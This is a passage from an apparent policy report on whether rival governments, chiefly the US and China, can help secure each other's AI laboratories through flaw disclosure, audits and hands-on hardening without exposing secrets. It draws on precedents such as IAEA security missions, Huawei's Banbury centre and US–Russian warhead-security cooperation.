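Repairing a flaw can also expose past spying. Once the flaw is public, defenders know what an attack through it looks like and can search old records for one. An intelligence service that reports a flaw it has been using may lose an operation that is still running and reveal where it has been. It has reason to remove its traces before reporting the flaw, or not to report it at all.

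Keeping a flaw secret also has risks. The NSA used a flaw in Windows for more than five years before somebody stole the tool that exploited it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the agency, and the thieves published the tool in April. In May, North Korean hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disabled computers in about 150 countries, including some at Chinese universities and petrol stations. Most victims were organisations that had not installed the fix.

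AI has made software flaws much easier to find, but repairs have not kept pace. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has used the company's strongest models to search important software for flaws. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reports these totals as of 2 November for open-source software, whose code anyone can read.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 37,966 |
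| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

Maintainers had thus repaired about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. By May they had repaired 97 of 1,596, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The repaired share had since doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known repair had tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

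Counts of repaired flaws differ, but on any of them, finding flaws is no longer the hard part. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. But Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies in the project also repair their own software quietly, and that none of these repairs appear in the ledger. Those companies verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), but the number they have repaired is not public.

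A list of reported but unrepaired flaws would be valuable to a rival's hackers, though less so than its length suggests. VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding. At that rate, 4,458 flaws would include about 20 that attackers use. A capable intelligence service with a private list would pick usable flaws at a higher rate, and even 20 would be plenty for a year.

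Governments that wanted to help each other could pay for repairs instead of exchanging lists of flaws. Maintainers are short of time, and weak reports waste it. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program used by a huge number of devices, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service as not being security flaws. An engineer who checks reports and writes repairs for such a project helps every laboratory that uses it, and works in public, where others can look for a planted weakness.

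Faster discovery also makes secret flaws less valuable to the intelligence services that hoard them. RAND researchers estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stockpile of secret flaws each year. At that rate, a flaw has an 84% chance of lasting three years without anyone else finding it. If AI raised the rate to a hypothetical 40%, the chance would fall to 22%, and a service that reported the flaw would give up much less. There are signs that different searchers are finding the same flaws. Anthropic's ledger marks more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, though some may be Anthropic's models finding the same flaw twice. VulnCheck also noticed that maintainers had repaired some flaws before Anthropic reported them.

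Anthropic's ledger also uses a technique that governments suspicious of each other could borrow. Before it reveals a flaw, the company publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once the description is public, anyone can check that the two match. A government that did the same could later prove that it had known of a flaw by a certain date and had reported it soon afterwards, but not that it hadn't already known for years or that it wasn't holding back other flaws.

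Publishing a repair is also dangerous, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. Anthropic attributes a large fraction of real-world harm to flaws that are already public but that only some users have repaired. An AI laboratory with a good security team can install a repair within hours, while a provincial ministry may take months. This delay has an advantage for a helper, because the laboratory it wants to protect from criminals closes the hole first, while its own intelligence service can keep using the flaw against slower targets for a while longer, although criminals can too.

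## Can rivals audit each other's AI security without learning how to defeat it?

A repair protects nothing until someone installs it, and a laboratory can wrongly believe it has done so. An outside auditor may catch the mistake, but if the auditor works for a rival, the findings may also reach that rival's intelligence service.

### What an auditor has to see

Suppose a laboratory says that no employee acting alone can copy its model weights. To check this, an auditor needs the network layout, to see which machines connect to the servers that hold the weights, and the access lists, to see who can log in to those servers. Logs show whether staff followed the rules last month. The auditor also has to inspect doors, cages and cameras, because someone who can remove a disk from a server can take the weights without a password. The results of earlier tests, in which friendly attackers tried to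 break in, show how well the defences work against an attack.

All of this would help a spy. An access list identifies people worth recruiting, and logs show a normal working day that an intruder can imitate. But the spy would still have to search this material for weaknesses, while a list of failed controls identifies them directly. An entry such as "the backup server still accepts old contractor passwords" could save an intelligence service months of work, and it stays useful until the laboratory fixes the server.

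### How much a verdict gives away

An auditor can withhold the list of results and announce only whether the laboratory passed. Suppose an audit covers twenty controls, each equally likely to pass or fail, independently of the others. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so the full list carries 20 bits and identifies one of 2²⁰, or about a million, possible lists. An overall verdict carries at most one bit, and less if one answer is more likely.

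| What the rival receives | Average information, in bits |
|---|---|
| The result for every control | 20 |
| The number of controls that passed | 3.2 |
| Whether at least ten passed | 0.98 |
| Whether all twenty passed | 0.00002 |
| Whether all twenty passed, with a new verdict after each repair | 2 |
| The number that passed, with a new score after each repair | 20 |

Asking whether all twenty passed gives away almost nothing on average, because the rival already expects the answer to be no.

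The last two rows apply when the laboratory works through the controls in an order the rival knows, repairs any that are broken and gets a new result after each one. If the verdict changes from fail to pass after the fourteenth control, the rival learns that the fourteenth was broken and that the last six already worked, which is seven of the twenty original results. On average, the rival learns two results from the verdicts. A score reveals all twenty by the end, because it rises whenever the laboratory repairs a broken control and stays the same when the control already worked.

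Those faults are already repaired, so knowing about them helps a rival mostly against other laboratories with similar habits. A rival that can choose which controls each verdict covers is more dangerous. If one control is broken, the rival can request a verdict on half the list, then on half of whichever part contains the fault, and find it within five verdicts, before anyone has repaired it. The two sides should agree in advance which controls each verdict will cover, and announce verdicts on set dates rather than after each repair.

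A laboratory with good security has less to reveal. If each control has a 90% chance of passing, the full list of results carries 9.4 bits, and a verdict on whether all twenty passed carries 0.53. Bits don't measure harm, however. Whether contractors can log in with only a password may matter more to a thief than the other nineteen results together.

The laboratory needs the full list of flaws to repair them, but the rival can make do with the verdict. Because the auditor sees everything, the choice of auditor matters more than the wording of the announcement.

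### Nuclear security missions

Since the 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency has reviewed how countries guard their nuclear sites. The rules are in its *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014). A review begins only when a government asks for one. The agency chooses the experts in consultation with the host government, which sees their personal details and approves the experts before they are invited. The host also decides what sensitive information to show them and which of their recommendations to follow.

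At the end of a mission, the team destroys or returns its sensitive notes. The host gets one copy of the report and the IAEA keeps another, which it may not show to others without the host's express permission. Since 2016 the agency has also run a database to help countries learn from each other's missions. The database leaves out failings and includes good practices only if the host agrees.

This protection may prevent a team from seeing what kind of attack the host has prepared for, or how long its barriers would delay an intruder. Without this information, the team may be unable to say whether the defences would work, so it reviews how the host reaches its own judgement. The guidelines describe a mission as a peer review and expressly not as an audit.

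Both the United States and China have accepted these terms. A specialist from Sandia, the American weapons laboratory, led a two-week mission to China that visited the Fangjiashan nuclear power plant and publicly called China's nuclear security "strong and sustainable" (IAEA, 2017). The United States hosted missions in 2013 and 2024. The 2024 mission's nine-person team, led by a Canadian, visited a research reactor at Sandia (IAEA, 2024). None of the team's members came from China or Russia.

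The missions are good evidence that rivals will let foreigners review their security if the hosts control what the reviewers see. But the reports are secret, so it is hard to tell how much such reviews improve security. The hosts also did not offer their most sensitive sites. Fangjiashan is a power plant, while a laboratory that holds unreleased model weights is more like a warhead store.

### Britain's inspection of Huawei equipment

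Britain has examined the products of Huawei, a Chinese company, much more closely. British telephone networks already used a lot of its equipment when, in November 2010, Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, near Oxford, under an arrangement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff, 38 of them at the end of 2018, needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had the final say on which products they examined, and the accountants Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

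In 2018 the centre completed 39 product evaluations and told British network operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, including default passwords and weak cryptography, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). The National Cyber Security Centre attributed the defects to poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state. The oversight board, whose deputy chair was a Huawei executive, could still offer "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term.

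One obstacle was that the inspectors could not show that the source code they read was the code running in British networks. Programmers write source code, and other software turns it into the "binary" that a machine runs. Huawei's process for this was so disorderly that the centre could not reliably reproduce the same binary. The centre had described many of the underlying problems in 2016, and Huawei had rejected its findings.

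Huawei later did better on specific faults. During 2020 it fixed every vulnerability the centre reported and supplied eight software builds whose source code inspectors could link to the finished product. The board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) nevertheless found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software that year. Ten years of close inspection had led the company to fix many vulnerabilities but had not stopped it from introducing new ones.

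The inspection also revealed Huawei's flaws to a foreign intelligence service, because the National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, which, like the NSA, spies on foreign communications as well as protecting its own country's. The flaws could be useful for spying, since networks in many other countries use Huawei equipment and some flaws persisted from one version to the next. *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, raised the possibility that finding flaws for GCHQ to exploit was the inspection's real purpose, but offered no evidence. Fortune (2019) reported that Huawei's later laboratories in Germany and Belgium admitted network operators but not intelligence agencies, which may mean that Huawei preferred to keep such agencies out where it could.

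Huawei accepted this scrutiny because it wanted to sell equipment in Britain, but even that reward did not last. In July 2020 the British government advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products, because new American sanctions would make it harder for the inspectors to vouch for them. A Chinese laboratory that lets Americans examine the servers that hold its model weights would need some other reward.

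### Reading rooms for Windows

Microsoft lets governments read the source code of Windows and other products to look for backdoors. China joined the scheme in 2003 through a state testing centre that analysts have since identified as part of the Ministry of State Security. Microsoft's *China Information Technology Security Certification Center Source Code Review Lab Opened* (2003) lists Beijing Topsec among the organisations that gained access through the centre's reading room. Investigators later linked Topsec to the theft of American health-insurance data.

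According to Microsoft's *Transparency Centers*, visitors to these rooms work on a private network for between a day and two weeks, and may bring only tools that the company has approved. They can also compare individual binaries with the ones Microsoft ships, which deals with the problem that the inspectors in Banbury could not solve. But visitors can still remember any flaws they notice. There is no public evidence that an attack on Windows began in one of these rooms, though such an origin would be hard to detect.

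The access also won little trust. Microsoft conceded that sharing source code "only proves there is source code" (Fortune, 2017). It opened a new centre in Beijing in 2016, but Claims Journal (2025) reports that nobody has visited one in China since 2019, and the company has closed them. Microsoft says in The Standard's *Microsoft retreats in China* that the Chinese government has never accepted a foreign operating system as compliant with its "safe and reliable" purchasing rules. The government also wanted to promote Chinese software, so perhaps no inspection would have satisfied it.

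### Agreed sensors

The Open Skies Treaty, which came into force in 2002, lets inspectors fly almost anywhere but limits how much detail they can see. A country gets 72 hours' notice of a surveillance flight and may change the route only for safety reasons. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the cameras may show nothing finer than 30 centimetres, which is coarser than commercial satellite pictures. At that resolution a car covers roughly 15 by 6 pixels, enough to count vehicles but not to read a number plate.

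The members check the limit together. DefenseMirror's *Russia To Use Digital Video Cameras On Surveillance Flights* describes 64 experts from 22 countries testing the cameras on Russian aircraft. Any new technology must also be commercially available to every member, so no country can bring a camera that the others don't understand.

An AI laboratory could also have an agreed sensor, such as a meter on the only cable out of the servers that store the model weights. The meter could report whether daily traffic stayed below the one-gigabyte limit in the earlier example. Both sides would know beforehand exactly what it measured, and the reading would reveal nothing about passwords or staff. But the meter would not detect someone carrying the weights out on a disk.

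Despite technical agreement, political disputes led the United States to withdraw from the Open Skies Treaty in 2020 and Russia to leave a year later. The United States complained, among other things, that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad.

### Devices that show only a verdict

Some measurements are too revealing for any inspector to see, even at low resolution. Information barriers are meant for these cases. They are devices or procedures that show a verdict but not the data behind it. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed one between 1996 and 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative, to let the agency confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from a weapon without learning anything about the weapon's design.

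The host's staff put the container into a shielded chamber, where detectors record the gamma rays and neutrons it gives off. A computer inside the barrier checks whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade and whether there is more than an agreed amount. It compares each result with a threshold, lights a green or red lamp and erases the measurements. The inspector sees only the lamps, so the three answers reveal at most three bits. If anyone opens the enclosure, a switch cuts the power and the data are lost.

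The host must believe that the device doesn't leak secrets, for instance through a hidden transmitter or the timing of the lamps. The inspector must believe that the green lamp depends on the plutonium and that the host hasn't wired it to stay on. Testing the device on harmless samples with known contents helps, but a clever cheat could rig it to work properly only during tests.

Choosing devices at random helps more. Suppose the host supplies ten supposedly identical devices, and the inspector picks one to use and takes the other nine apart. If the host has rigged one of the ten, the inspector has a nine in ten chance of dismantling it rather than using it. This works only if dismantling would reveal the tampering. The inspector also has to examine the devices before the measurement, because the host will never release one that has been used on a warhead.

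Engineers built working prototypes, but the initiative ended in 2002 and the governments never used the system to verify any weapons material.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test, published in *Nature*, that avoids recording the secret. It borrows the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead and strikes an array of detectors. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 3,200 neutrons reach one of them. Before the test, the host secretly loads that detector with 1,800 counts, so it finishes at about 5,000. The host loads every other detector to reach the same total. For a genuine warhead of any design, the inspector therefore sees about 5,000 counts on every detector.

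Now suppose the host has replaced the plutonium with something else, and 3,500 neutrons get through. The detector's final count is about 5,300. Chance variation is only about 70 counts, so the inspector notices the discrepancy.

The host might try to load the detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the inspector first picks a reference warhead from a deployed missile, because a warhead on a deployed missile is very likely to be real. The host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set to use on the reference and which on the item under test. A host that prepared one set for a real warhead and one for a fake has a one in two chance of going undetected in a single round, and about a one in a thousand chance over ten rounds.

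A Princeton team demonstrated the physics in 2016, using small cubes of steel and aluminium in place of warhead parts. But the method hides a warhead's design only when the items being compared match. A mismatch leaves a pattern in the detectors, so an honest host that set a warhead down slightly crooked could reveal part of the design.

### What could work at an AI laboratory

Many server chips already support remote attestation, which resembles an information barrier. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key into the chip. When the server starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it is loading. The auditor sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hash. The auditor can check the signature against the manufacturer's public certificate and can tell from the random number that the answer is fresh. Auditors could therefore confirm that thousands of servers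 run an approved setup without anyone visiting them. Attestation would also have helped the Banbury inspectors by tying the software they examined to the software in use.

A rival can sometimes work out a setup from its hash. If the setup depends on ten yes-or-no choices, the rival can compute all 1,024 possible hashes and see which one matches. A checking device inside the laboratory could instead compare the hash with a list of approved setups and send out only a yes or a no.

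The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is awkward for an American auditing servers with Huawei chips or a Chinese official auditing servers with Nvidia chips. And the laboratory under audit can always attack its own servers physically, which an outside hacker rarely gets close enough to do. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory with equipment costing under $1,000. They extracted signing keys from current Intel and AMD server processors and could then forge attestations, including those for Nvidia's AI chips.

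Cryptographic proofs do not require rivals to trust a chip. A laboratory could publish a hash of its access log and then prove that two authorised people approved every copy of the weights recorded in it, without revealing any names. But the proof would not show that the log is complete, so it would miss any copy that somebody made without recording it.

Research on these methods has mostly focused on checking other rules, such as limits on training dangerous models. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues identify six largely independent ways for states to check such rules. One relies on security features in the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. The researchers conclude that states could "eventually" verify compliance, but that many of the technologies still need to be built or seriously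 tested. Bucknall and colleagues see fairly low risks in verification research, but those are the risks of developing the tools together. Using the tools inside a working laboratory would carry more risk.

Auditors from a neutral state could see the full list of failures and give the rival only the verdict. But few neutral countries have the necessary expertise, and both sides' intelligence services would want to read the auditors' files. Neutrality is also hard to verify. For decades, governments bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the company, and they read many of the buyers' messages. A neutral team for AI would need at least the IAEA's rule that the host country must approve every inspector.

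The cheapest arrangement, which also reveals the least, is for each government to audit its own laboratories against a shared checklist and tell the other only whether they passed. This would be nearly worthless in arms control, because a state that hides missiles gains from lying about them. But a laboratory with poor security mostly harms itself, so its government has much less reason to fake a pass. The government might still do so to save money or to get what the other side had promised in return.

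Honest mistakes are a bigger problem for self-audits. Huawei rejected the 2016 findings that later proved correct, and presumably it did not intend to leave its products insecure. The two governments could test their auditors by sending both teams to the same mock laboratory, where a third party has planted twenty faults, and comparing how many each team finds. This would show whether the auditors are competent without exposing a real server, but it would not show whether they report honestly at home.

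### Why a laboratory is harder to check than a warhead

An AI laboratory is harder to inspect than a warhead, which changes little between inspections and can be compared with another of its type. There is no laboratory that everyone agrees is secure and that could serve as a reference. Laboratories also install software and change staff every week, so a yearly verdict may be out of date within days. Continuous monitoring would keep the verdict current, but reporting a fault as soon as it appeared would tell the rival's hackers when to attack. Even delaying the report by some months helps only if the laboratory has repaired the fault by then.

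Auditors could also miss undeclared copies of a model's weights. Warhead inspectors worry about undeclared weapons too, but those take rare materials and large facilities to make, whereas an engineer can copy model weights in hours. An auditor might correctly pass every server on the laboratory's list while another copy sits on a poorly protected test machine that nobody thought to include.

Much of security also depends on what people do. A meter can check a data limit and attestation can check software, but a person has to find out whether a guard would challenge a stranger with a convincing badge, and that person will learn other things in the process. The IAEA's missions rely on this kind of expert judgement, so their rules concentrate on choosing the experts and controlling their notes rather than on instruments.

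The answers to some audit questions can reveal too much. If a laboratory passes at RAND's SL3 but fails at SL4, a rival's intelligence service learns that one of the service's standard operations would probably succeed against it. Rivals could avoid this by asking auditors only whether a laboratory meets SL3. A pass would reassure both governments about the threat from criminals and terrorists, whom they both fear, and each government could privately test its own laboratories' defences against the other.

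## Can a rival harden a specific system without learning how to break into it?

An auditor who finds that a laboratory's backup server still accepts old contractor passwords only has to report it, but the engineer who repairs the server needs to know much more. Some programs may log in every night with those passwords, so the engineer must find out which ones do, what would stop working if the passwords were disabled, and who can approve a night without backups. By the time the server is safe, the engineer knows it about as well as the staff who run it.

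Hands-on hardening therefore exposes the recipient more than any other form of help. It can also do the most to keep the helper's intelligence service out. In the invented example of a laboratory with five ways in, closing four of them cut that service's yearly chance of breaking in from 0.83 to 0.30. But dishonest engineers could close the same four and add a new one for their own service, and the laboratory's tests might not detect it.

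Even a narrow job reveals a lot. Suppose American engineers fit a data-rate limit to a Chinese laboratory's weight servers, and the laboratory wants stealing the weights to take at least 2,000 days. If it asks for a limit of three gigabytes a day, the engineers can work out that the weights take up about six terabytes. At two bytes per number, the model has about three trillion parameters, a figure the laboratory may never have announced. The engineers also learn which traffic the device must let through, and a thief could disguise stolen data as that traffic.

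### How helpers have planted access

In 1979 Soviet workers began building a new American embassy in Moscow. They cast many of the concrete parts off-site, where no American could watch. By 1985 the Americans had found listening devices throughout the building and stopped the work. They could not be sure of removing devices built into the structure, so they eventually replaced the top floors, using American workers and materials.

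A more recent but disputed case resembles security help more closely. China built the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa as a gift and equipped it with computers. *Le Monde* reported in 2018 that the building's servers had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years, which China denied.

A helper can also plant access after years of honest work. A volunteer using the name Jia Tan spent about two years improving XZ Utils, a free data-compression program found on many Linux computers, and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024 the volunteer added a backdoor that would have let its owner into many of those computers. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by accident while investigating why logins were taking half a second longer than usual. He could trace the fault because the code was open. Even fewer people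 would be in a position to make such a discovery inside a rival's private data centre.

### Why some safeguards are harder to hand over

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offered a theory in 2024 of why the United States gave some nuclear safeguards to rivals and withheld others. He argues that the more a safeguard is built into the system it protects, the more tacit knowledge and trust it takes to transfer it.

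A fence works much the same way whatever it protects, so its supplier does not need to know what is behind it. A lock deep inside a warhead has to fit the wiring and the explosives, so its designers must either learn about the recipient's warhead or reveal their own. Experts from both countries have to work together on such a lock, and governments allow this only if they trust their experts to know when to stop sharing information. Earlier contact between the experts builds that trust.

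Ding used archives and 20 interviews to study four cases. The table arranges them by the kind of safeguard and the strength of the ties between the experts.

| | Simple safeguard | Safeguard built deep into the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak ties** | Soviet Union, 1961–1963: the United States shared the idea of coded locks | China, 1990s, and Pakistan, after 2001: the United States withheld its coded locks |
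| **Strong ties** | No case | Russia, 1994–2007: the two sides developed warhead monitoring together |

The pattern fits the theory, but four cases can't establish much. Guessing by coin toss would get all four outcomes right one time in 16, and scholars usually know how historical cases ended before choosing them. The United States was the helper every time, so its laws and habits may explain part of the result. Strength of ties is also hard to measure independently of the outcome. American and Chinese weapons scientists had been meeting since 1978, and if Washington had shared the locks in 1994, those meetings might now count as strong ties.

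The distinction between simple and built-in safeguards has better support, because it also shows up within a single relationship.

### What Pakistan accepted and refused

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration worried that terrorists might get hold of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, 2007) revealed that the administration had spent almost $100 million over six years on a highly classified programme to help secure them. According to the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, the aid included fences, intrusion detectors, surveillance and identification systems, helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material. The Americans also paid for a training centre, which the Pakistani newspaper Dawn described as unfinished when it was due to be running.

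The administration debated helping Pakistan add coded locks to its nuclear weapons. It decided not to, according to a passage by Sanger and Broad quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007), even though the United States had earlier helped France and Russia with sensitive aspects of nuclear security. American lawyers saw legal obstacles. Pakistan wanted only the general concept, because it feared that an American lock would contain a hidden switch for disabling its weapons.

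The fear was reasonable. A coded lock is designed to stop a weapon from working, so a supplier would have to add very little to disable the weapon. The owner would struggle to test for this. If a lock takes a six-digit code and shuts down after a few wrong tries, nobody can try all million codes to see whether one of them disables the weapon. Pakistani officials later said their country had developed its own coded locks, though outsiders can't check how good they are.

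Pakistan accepted perimeter equipment but refused a foreign device inside the weapon, although the helper and the years were the same. Political relations alone cannot explain that difference, so this case is better evidence for Ding's distinction than a comparison between countries.

The Americans could not tell what their money had achieved, because Pakistan would not say where its warheads were or exactly how it used the equipment. *Holes Emerge in Secret US Shield of Pakistan Nukes* (Quinn 2007) quotes an American official as saying, "You are never sure what you really accomplished." But Pakistan could not keep everything secret, because a supplier knows which sensor models it delivered and can study how to fool them.

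### Blankets, fences and a list of Russia's warheads

The Nunn-Lugar programme, which Congress created in 1991 to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, also began with equipment used outside the weapon. The first American offer Russia accepted was armoured blankets to cover warheads on trains from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, according to a former leader of a Pentagon team in the programme, in an account published by the Stimson Center, an American think tank. Railway cars and tools for emergency crews followed. When the Americans bought 50 kilometres of triple-layered fencing with sensors, the Russian directorate that guards the warheads shipped it to the sites and installed it itself, so that no American would see them.

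Protection that stays outside the weapon can still reveal something about it. American engineers designed containers for "pits", the cores of dismantled warheads, and had to discuss how large Russian pits were and how much heat they gave off. The supplier needed these facts to build containers that fitted, just as a supplier of AI security needs to know the size of a model's weights.

A later project came much closer to the secrets. In the mid-1990s the Russian storage sites sent their records to headquarters by fax and other secure lines, and the directorate estimated that a full count of its warheads would take two or three weeks. The Americans offered a computerised inventory that could finish one within hours. To demonstrate it, they set up a mock control centre in Moscow in 1995 and filled its database with old, unclassified information, since the Russians would load the real data themselves.

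The Russians worried about hidden backdoors and about eavesdropping on the signals that computers give off. The Pentagon paid for Russian programmers to fly to California and read the source code of the Oracle database at the company's headquarters, without even a pen. Russian specialists X-rayed the hardware, reviewed the software again before each site opened and supplied their own encryption. The Americans put shielding into the walls of the server rooms. They also built the command centre in Moscow, but the Russians did not let them in once it was finished.

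The shielding is a rare public example of a helper paying to close a route its own spies might have used. Washington evidently valued reliable control of Russian warheads more than the chance to eavesdrop. But American export law kept the classified shielding standards out of the deal, so the Russians got the best commercial material instead. American eavesdroppers may therefore have kept methods that the commercial material did not block.

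The project exposed more over time. The directorate hid its sites at first, but the network eventually had equipment at about 40 of them, and the Stimson Center's account names many of the bases. The Americans also exposed something about their own warhead inventory, because they were developing a new system for it at the same time, also with Oracle software, and the two systems were quite similar. A Russian who found a weakness in the Russian system would have had a good idea where to look in the American one. But the two sides never had to exchange serial numbers, passcodes or dismantlement schedules.

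### Monitoring warheads without sharing the codes

The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, an agreement that the United States and Russia signed in December 1994, let their weapons designers work together on the safety of the warheads themselves. *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023) collects the memories of 22 participants. Most are proud of what they did, so their accounts are better evidence of how the exchange worked than of how much it improved safety.

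The participants sorted information into three classes: what neither side would reveal under any conditions, what only American and Russian specialists could see, and what anyone could see. They had learned to work close to secret information in 1988, when the two countries measured each other's nuclear tests. The Russians feared that the measuring cables would also pick up signals that revealed secrets, and found it hard to explain this without revealing the secrets themselves. The solution was to filter out the high-frequency part of the signal, which the measurement did not need.

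The exchange's most ambitious project began with a Russian system for monitoring a warhead inside its container. Sandia, an American laboratory, was developing a similar one. Each side gave the other its system to test, and the tests showed that both worked and did much the same job. Because each side could take the other's equipment apart, the hardware could not contain anything that had to stay secret.

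They tested the Russian version in a mock warhead store in southern Moscow, which opened in December 1999. Mann, Sviridov and Zimovets describe a typical run in *Weapon Storage Technology Demonstration Facility*. A truck delivers a container. Staff check it, attach a monitoring device, enter the container in the inventory and lock it in a vault. From there the device reports regularly to an alarm station on the site and another 15 kilometres away. The building imitated the workings of a military store without copying any particular one.

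In the next stage, known by its Russian initials as TOBOS, the engineers moved the system to a Defence Ministry research centre near Saint Petersburg and tested versions for stores, lorries and trains. According to Ding, they did this without sharing codes or performance limits. Knowing a performance limit, such as how far someone can move a container before the alarm sounds, would help a thief. Andrey Sviridov, a Russian engineer on the project, recalls that the ministry later introduced some of the technology at its own facilities.

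According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons*, success on such sensitive subjects depended in the end on personal trust. Yuri Barmakov, who directed the Russian institute that developed the monitoring system, admits that the institute also first joined out of curiosity and material interest, at a time when even a small American contract was a great help. Chinese AI laboratories are not similarly short of money, so they would have less reason to accept the exposure.

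The exchange lapsed after about a decade. It expired in 2005 according to Hecker's roundtable, while Ding follows the case to 2007. Several American participants think it lost focus when officials added arms control and other goals. Olga Vorontsova, who worked at a Russian weapons institute, remembers the last contracts as smaller but more sensitive, and negotiations over legal liability then delayed new ones. Russian and American officials had accepted work on containers, but work on verifying dismantlement brought the experts closer to the design of the warheads.

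### From the guards to the weight servers

These cases suggest how to limit exposure at an AI laboratory, starting from the outside.

The helper can pay for guards, fences and locked server rooms without visiting the site, as the Americans did with Russia's fences. The laboratory should choose the equipment itself and buy it from ordinary stock, so that the helper cannot tamper with a particular lock or camera. It should also keep the cameras off any network that reaches the weights. These measures cost the helper's intelligence service little access if it steals data over the internet, and more if it relies on someone who walks out with a disk. Criminals who break in over the internet also lose little access, so perimeter help leaves much of the danger in place.

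The laboratory can build its own version of a safeguard from a general description. A helper might explain the two-person rule for copying weights, and the laboratory's programmers would write the software. Pakistan wanted to handle coded locks this way, and the Soviet Union could do the same with what it heard about them in the early 1960s. The helper sees none of the code, but it also can't tell whether the code works. The same uncertainty bothered American officials about Pakistan.

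A general description may not be enough for the servers that hold the weights. The helper could supply a reference design, a complete working example that the laboratory studies and then adapts. Engineers from both sides could build and attack it in a neutral building, much like the mock laboratory suggested for training. They could watch a data limit fail and correct it without seeing a real server. The laboratory would then build its own version, with its own keys, alarm thresholds and exceptions, without admitting anyone from the helper's side.

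The design would still give the helper's service a starting point. If the laboratory copied the design too closely, it would also copy any flaw the helper had noticed and kept quiet about. A design that needed restricted American chips would also be subject to export controls. Russian officials believed they had been promised fast American computers during the warhead exchange, and the refusal damaged relations for years.

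The helper can reveal even less by only telling the recipient whether it is on the right track. American officials helped France with its nuclear weapons this way in the 1970s, partly because American law restricted what they could tell the French. French scientists described their plans, and the Americans indicated whether they would work. The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed the practice in 1989. Similarly, a Chinese laboratory could describe how it planned to isolate the servers that hold its model weights, and an American expert could say only whether the plan would work.

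The recipient can reveal a great deal about itself by asking a question, even if the helper reveals little by answering yes or no. France could accept this exposure because the United States was an ally. A rival could hide its real plan among seven equally plausible alternatives and ask about all eight. The helper's spies would have only a one in eight chance of guessing which one the rival built, though the helper's experts would have eight times as much to read.

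The recipient can test the helper's honesty in a similar way, for example by including four plans that it knows have serious flaws. A helper that approved flawed plans half the time would approve at least one of the four with a probability of 15/16. But a clever helper would point out every flaw that the recipient had probably noticed and stay silent about the one that its own intelligence service could use. A "no" is therefore more useful than a "yes", because the recipient can then look for the flaw itself, but it can't be sure why the helper approved a plan.

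If the helper does take part in testing a real server, the cable filter of 1988 is a good model. For example, a meter that checks a data limit could leave out the time of each transfer, because those times might reveal when the laboratory finished training a model.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A stolen warhead is missing from storage, and its monitoring device stops reporting from there. Copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so an inventory system like TOBOS would not detect the theft. To detect it, a laboratory has to monitor who reads the files and what leaves the building. This monitoring covers the staff's ordinary work, so a helper who sets it up learns far more than one who attaches a sensor to a container.

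Unlike a fence, software also keeps changing after it is installed. The Russian programmers in California could read one version of the database, but an update can add code that version lacked. In 2020, investigators found that Russian hackers had hidden a backdoor in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software, which up to 18,000 customers had installed. SolarWinds was a victim, but a dishonest supplier could add a backdoor the same way, years after its product had passed inspection.

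A laboratory could review every update before installing it, but it would run software with publicly known flaws during each review. If updates arrive every four weeks and each review takes three, that is three-quarters of the time. Attackers may now need only hours to exploit a flaw, so delaying updates out of distrust of the helper could let in the criminals whom both governments want to keep out.

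Finally, warheads are in storage most of the time, while a laboratory's most valuable models are often running, either to answer users or to help train their successors. Protecting weights in use means fitting the safeguard to the laboratory's own software and hardware. Under Ding's theory, this kind of help requires the most trust.

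## What have the United States and China discussed sharing?

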